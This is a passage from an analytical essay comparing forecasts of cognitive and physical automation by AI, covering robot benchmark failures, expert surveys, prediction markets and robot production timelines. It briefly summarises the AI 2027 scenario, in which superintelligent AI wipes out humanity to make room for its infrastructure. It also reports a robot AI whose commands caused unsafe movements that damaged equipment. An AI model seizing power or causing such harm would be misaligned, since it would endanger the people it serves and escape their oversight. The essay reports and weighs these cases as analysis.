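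The mistakes that AI makes with robots illustrate the paradox. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-6 Astra's individual movements across 12 sets of manipulation tasks. The model had to state the purpose of each movement, and a second copy judged whether the movement had achieved it. Only 0.2% of the failures involved the wrong object, category or order. Failed grasps were the most common failure, and three in five of them went wrong just as the gripper closed, typically because it was slightly too far to one side or at the wrong depth.

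The 0.2% rate of wrong choices is probably too low, because a movement would not count as a wrong choice if the model picked the wrong object and stated that as its purpose. But *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern by scoring four models on separate tests. Three of them followed instructions almost perfectly, and all four scored lower on general manipulation than on anything else.

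Specialized robot models have more trouble with understanding. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), which tests common sense in handling objects, no policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task.

The paradox has two readings that lead to very different forecasts. One is that physical skill takes far more computation than reasoning. Bara's model assumes this, so in it physical automation has to wait for many more chips. The other reading is that the computation is already affordable, and robots mainly lack training data and suitable hardware.

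Some evidence favors the first reading. In Hu and colleagues' simulated tasks, success rose from 38% to 73% to 100% as they moved from OpenAI's weaker models to its strongest. They also note that vision-language-action models are often orders of magnitude smaller than the leading general-purpose models. But stronger models usually differ in their training data and methods too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of computation.

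The results after local training, however, suggest that simple handling does not take enormous computation. The policies in Nguyen and colleagues' test can run on a laptop with a good graphics chip, and the best of them succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of the four robots after seeing 100 demonstrations per task. The tasks were easy, such as stacking bowls, so plastering a ceiling might still need a much larger model. The humanoid failed completely, which may mean that it needed a larger model, or that 100 demonstrations are too few when the robot also has to balance and walk.

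Some robots fail for reasons that more computation or more demonstrations would not obviously fix. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent 123 rounds improving a robot's software. The robot never completed its task with a fridge, and in the last 20 rounds it failed at the same step every time. The agent itself rarely held the robot back. For example, the robot's vision software could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was "the top shelf", and the agent could only write more and more rules to work around this. The agent's changes also kept passing their tests, which in software development usually shows that a change worked, but the robot got no closer to finishing the task.

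On balance, the second reading fits the evidence better for simple handling, though the two readings overlap somewhat. GPT-6 Astra controls robots without any robot training, so a big enough general-purpose model can apparently make up for some missing robot data. More chips would then help robots indirectly, by improving general-purpose models.

### Does general AI bring capable robots with it?

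Binder claims that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. He points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but could not see or think. People have also used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

For work of that kind, Binder's claim is true almost by definition, because operating a machine by remote control is a remote job. Today's failures don't refute the claim, because no current AI can do every remote job, as Binder says. The main question is how much physical work a skilled person could do through a robot, and how fast.

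Robots are limited partly by their sense of touch. In Leet and colleagues' test, the robot had to lift bowls by their thin walls, and its gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or had closed on nothing. Weaker models often let go of bowls they were already holding and tried again. Stronger models made up for the missing sense by reasoning, using an extra movement to lift the gripper and see whether the bowl came along.

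Retrying works less well when parts have to fit together. Du and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra eventually recovered from most failed grasps but from only about one in three alignment errors, and further attempts didn't help. The model had only camera images, even on tasks designed for robots with touch sensors. A human operator who could see the parts but not feel them might do little better. Robots probably need better sensors as well as better control for this sort of work.

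Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. The table shows the chance of finishing a job without a failure if every step is equally likely to succeed.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Robots complete more tasks when they can notice and correct their mistakes. GPT-6 Astra recovered from 58% of its failures by the end of a task. If a robot that succeeds at 98% of steps recovered from the same share of its failures, its chance of finishing a 50-step job would rise from 36% to about 65%. That is still too low for unsupervised work, and some mistakes, such as dropping a plate, can't be undone.

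Safety can be a problem even in a laboratory. Leet and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers stopped real-robot trials of GPT-6 Astra after 33 attempts because the model's commands repeatedly caused unsafe movements that damaged the equipment. Nguyen and colleagues cut short trials of two specialized models on particular tasks for safety reasons, in one case after a single attempt. An AI that could do every remote job would presumably control robots more safely, but a robot strong enough to carry bricks can still hurt someone when a part breaks. Keeping the robot behind a fence rules out much of the work that people do.

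Hu and colleagues say their system can't do anything that requires quick reactions, such as catching a ball. But Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that tasks that a five-second pause would ruin take up less than 1% of US labor time. A slow robot could still do nearly everything else, but the work would cost more because the same output would take more robots.

Robot hands are the hardest part to judge because nearly all of these results come from simple grippers. Binder expects robots to need less dexterity than people do, because engineers can redesign production and attach tools directly to a robot's arm. This is convincing for a new factory, but less so for the work of a heating technician, who has to deal with whatever is in an old basement. US workers spend more time handling things in unpredictable places than in places engineers could arrange in advance.

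Binder's growth estimate depends on automating construction, which makes up almost a fifth of the fastest-growing economy he models. Building sites are among the least predictable workplaces. The estimate doesn't require automating jobs such as babysitting, which contribute nothing to making machinery, but full automation would.

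## Forecasts that date physical and cognitive automation separately

AI is far better at computer work than at controlling robots, so giving one date for both cognitive and physical automation makes little sense. But few forecasters give separate dates. Published dates range from 2027 to 2098, and much of that spread comes from forecasters dating different events.

### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

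Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports its latest results, which date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about every occupation instead, they put the 50% date at 2098.

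Both questions include physical work, so those 56 years shouldn't be read as the time robots need to catch up with software. The first asks about what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes the instruction that came with it in 2023: "Think feasibility, not adoption." The second asks about full automation of labor, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply.

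Neither question therefore requires anyone to have built the machines in large numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That seems to be a misreading, and it would make the gap an estimate of deployment time, which respondents never gave.

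The two answers are also hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task in a heating technician's job, they can presumably do the job. Machines that can do every occupation should then be at least as likely by any given date as machines that can do every task, but respondents expect them decades later. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large and think that differences in definitions and wording may contribute. For example, respondents consider several particular occupations, such as surgeon, before the question about all occupations, which may make it harder to imagine every job being automated.

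| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation almost halved in two years. Changes in wording can't explain much of the fall between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts asked mostly identical questions in both surveys. The gap is also much smaller at lower probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, gives a combined forecast of a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. At a 50% chance, the gap grows from ten years to 69.

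Dates as late as 2098 depend heavily on how analysts process the survey answers. Some respondents name the years in which they expect the chance of automation to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others give the chance for particular years, which tends to produce later dates. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment.

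Suppose 51 of 100 researchers are sure that full automation will come by 2050, and the other 49 are sure it will come only after 2150. Averaging their probabilities puts the 50% date before 2050. If two of the 51 switch sides, the date moves past 2150. Real answers are less extreme, but when opinions are widely spread, a small change in method can still move the 50% date by decades.

The survey's sample may also make its dates later. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at any of six venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio notes that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at these venues. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more skeptical of explosive growth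 than staff at those companies were.

### Which forecasts require a robot

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In June 2026 it published the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast is 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast is 2047, both assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

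Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, which is half of the 80% chance the median panelist gave that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The date at which the chance reaches 50% must therefore be later than 2050.

The panel's definition excludes bricklayers, yet its date is eight years later than AI Impacts' date for every task, including bricklaying. Taken literally, the two forecasts contradict each other, because "every task" also includes the office work that the panel was asked about. They probably differ because different people answered, and because the panel's definition requires beating nine in ten professionals in every occupation it covers. That sounds harder than doing "every task", which respondents may picture as a long list of small chores.

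Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive. "Weakly general" AI is a single system that can pass a conversation test, answer common-sense and mathematics questions, and learn an old video game, none of which requires a body. The "first general" AI must pass harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. In late July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the stronger one.

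The stronger question also has harder cognitive tests, so the four years between these dates are not an estimate of how far robots lag behind software. Assembling the car is a demanding test because its many small parts have to line up, and GPT-6 Astra recovered from only about a third of its alignment errors in Du and colleagues' experiments. But one robot that builds one model car in a laboratory would be enough to pass, so the question could resolve years before any robot can plaster a ceiling.

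| Forecast | Physical work required | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, AI that can automate white-collar work | None | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" AI | Assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | All | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | None beyond what mainly non-physical jobs involve | 2050 (experts, if before 2100) |
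| AI Impacts, every occupation | All | 2098 |

The first row comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in November. They call this milestone top-expert-dominating AI. They describe it in one passage as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and in another as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. On its own, the second description could be read to include manual work such as plumbing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes the milestone as doing all digital tasks, which fits the first description. He also warns that people who discuss timelines often mean different things.

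Forecasts about people's own jobs create a similar confusion. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic employees. More than half of the Anthropic employees think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. Part of this difference must come from the jobs themselves, since Anthropic employees work mostly on computers, while purely digital activities take up only about half of the average American worker's time. Even AI that could do all of those activities would fall well short of 80% of the average worker's job.

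Differences in their jobs can't explain the whole gap, though. Dingel and Neiman estimate that 37% of US jobs can be done entirely from home. If everyone in those jobs expected AI to do nearly all digital work by 2030, far more than 5% of US adults would have said so. The two groups also disagree on a question unrelated to their own jobs. Among the staff, 91% think AI will likely be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

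### How long robots take to follow

Scenario writers come closest to forecasting the lag between cognitive and physical automation, because they have to describe what happens after AI takes over research. The shortest lag is in *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to the summary in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, AI becomes superintelligent late in 2027. In one ending, it wipes out humanity around the start of the next decade to make room for its own infrastructure. An AI that no longer needs people must have machines to mine, build and repair things, so this ending allows only about two or three years to produce them.

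Three years is too short to replace the world's manual workers, which would take 600 million robots by the earlier estimate. Denain and Rivière assume that factories will be making 200,000 robots a year at the end of 2027. Production would then have to double every 12 weeks to reach a total of 600 million in three years, but a new robot factory takes at least six months to build even in China. The scenario may need far fewer robots, though, because keeping data centers, mines and power plants running takes much less labor than today's whole economy.

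Denain and Rivière don't try to model how superintelligent AI would change the buildup, though its effect is the main reason to expect a short lag. With people in charge, replacing all manual workers would take roughly ten to fifteen years after robots become capable. AI managers could plan thousands of factory conversions at once and find substitutes for scarce parts, but they would still have to start with existing gear-grinding machines.

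Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the lag in Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* They divide the buildup into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without human labor, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software, and make a case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

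One argument for this view is that an automated factory can expand by copying itself, while better software requires new ideas, which may get harder to find. But copying requires materials, and Davidson and MacAskill also discuss limits from natural resources.

Even if the economy eventually doubles weekly, most of the wait for robots to take over comes before growth gets that fast. Davidson's earlier note with Hadshar gives enough numbers for a rough estimate. Starting from ten thousand robots that can reproduce without people, reaching 600 million takes about 16 doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and growth never accelerates, that takes 16 years. In the note, the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot stock, which shortens the total to two years at the fast end and about seven at the slow end.

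The slow end also casts doubt on weekly doubling. The robot stock would have to double more than 28 times before growth became that fast, turning ten thousand robots into nearly four trillion. Shortages of metal or energy would probably limit growth first. This hardly matters for full automation, because the robots would have replaced all manual workers long before then.

Jones and Tonetti's work supports a much longer lag, since they expect people to keep doing some physical tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building, for decades. Davidson and MacAskill consider how fast robots can multiply once they can do all the work of making robots, which is a narrower set of tasks. Both could be right if robots quickly came to do most of the work in mines and factories while people continued to rewire old houses.

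The length of the lag therefore depends on how soon robots can do the last physical tasks after AI can do all cognitive work, and on how much AI can speed up the building of factories. Lifland and colleagues give several methods for dating the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. These methods use measures of progress in software research, such as the speedup that AI companies report and the share of research tasks that AI does, so they are little help in estimating either the delay in robotics or the speedup in factory building.

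### How much the dates are worth

Forecast dates for cognitive automation change quickly. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts back by about three years and put superintelligence in 2034. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can take over coding at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

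Lifland and colleagues had many reasons for that last change, but the most influential was a report by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues calculated from the report that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Changing a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but the surprise also means that their earlier uncertainty ranges were probably too narrow.

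According to thezvi, many other forecasters revised their dates in response to the same report. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. When people rely on the same evidence, their agreement adds little evidence of its own. If the errors of any two respondents had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the average of 1,580 answers would be about as accurate as the average of three or four independent ones. AI Impacts' large sample reduces random noise but not a mistake that most AI researchers share, such as a poor understanding of gearboxes.

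Experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, attributes roughly half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Few of these forecasts have reached their target dates. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, including building a payment website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model. Coding agents in 2026 can probably do both, which suggests that the researchers were somewhat too cautious. But both tasks are cognitive, so the forecasts for robots may not have been too cautious.

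Portfolio reports that the panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. The actual share in 2030 will show which group better understood the spread of AI, but again mostly for work on computers.

Forecasts about physical work could be tested sooner. Denain and Rivière worked with Metaculus to release a series of questions on the future of robotics alongside their study. Such questions need careful definitions, because counts of humanoid robots already differ by a factor of two. The hours of paid work robots do would be a better measure than the number of robots, but few companies publish those hours.
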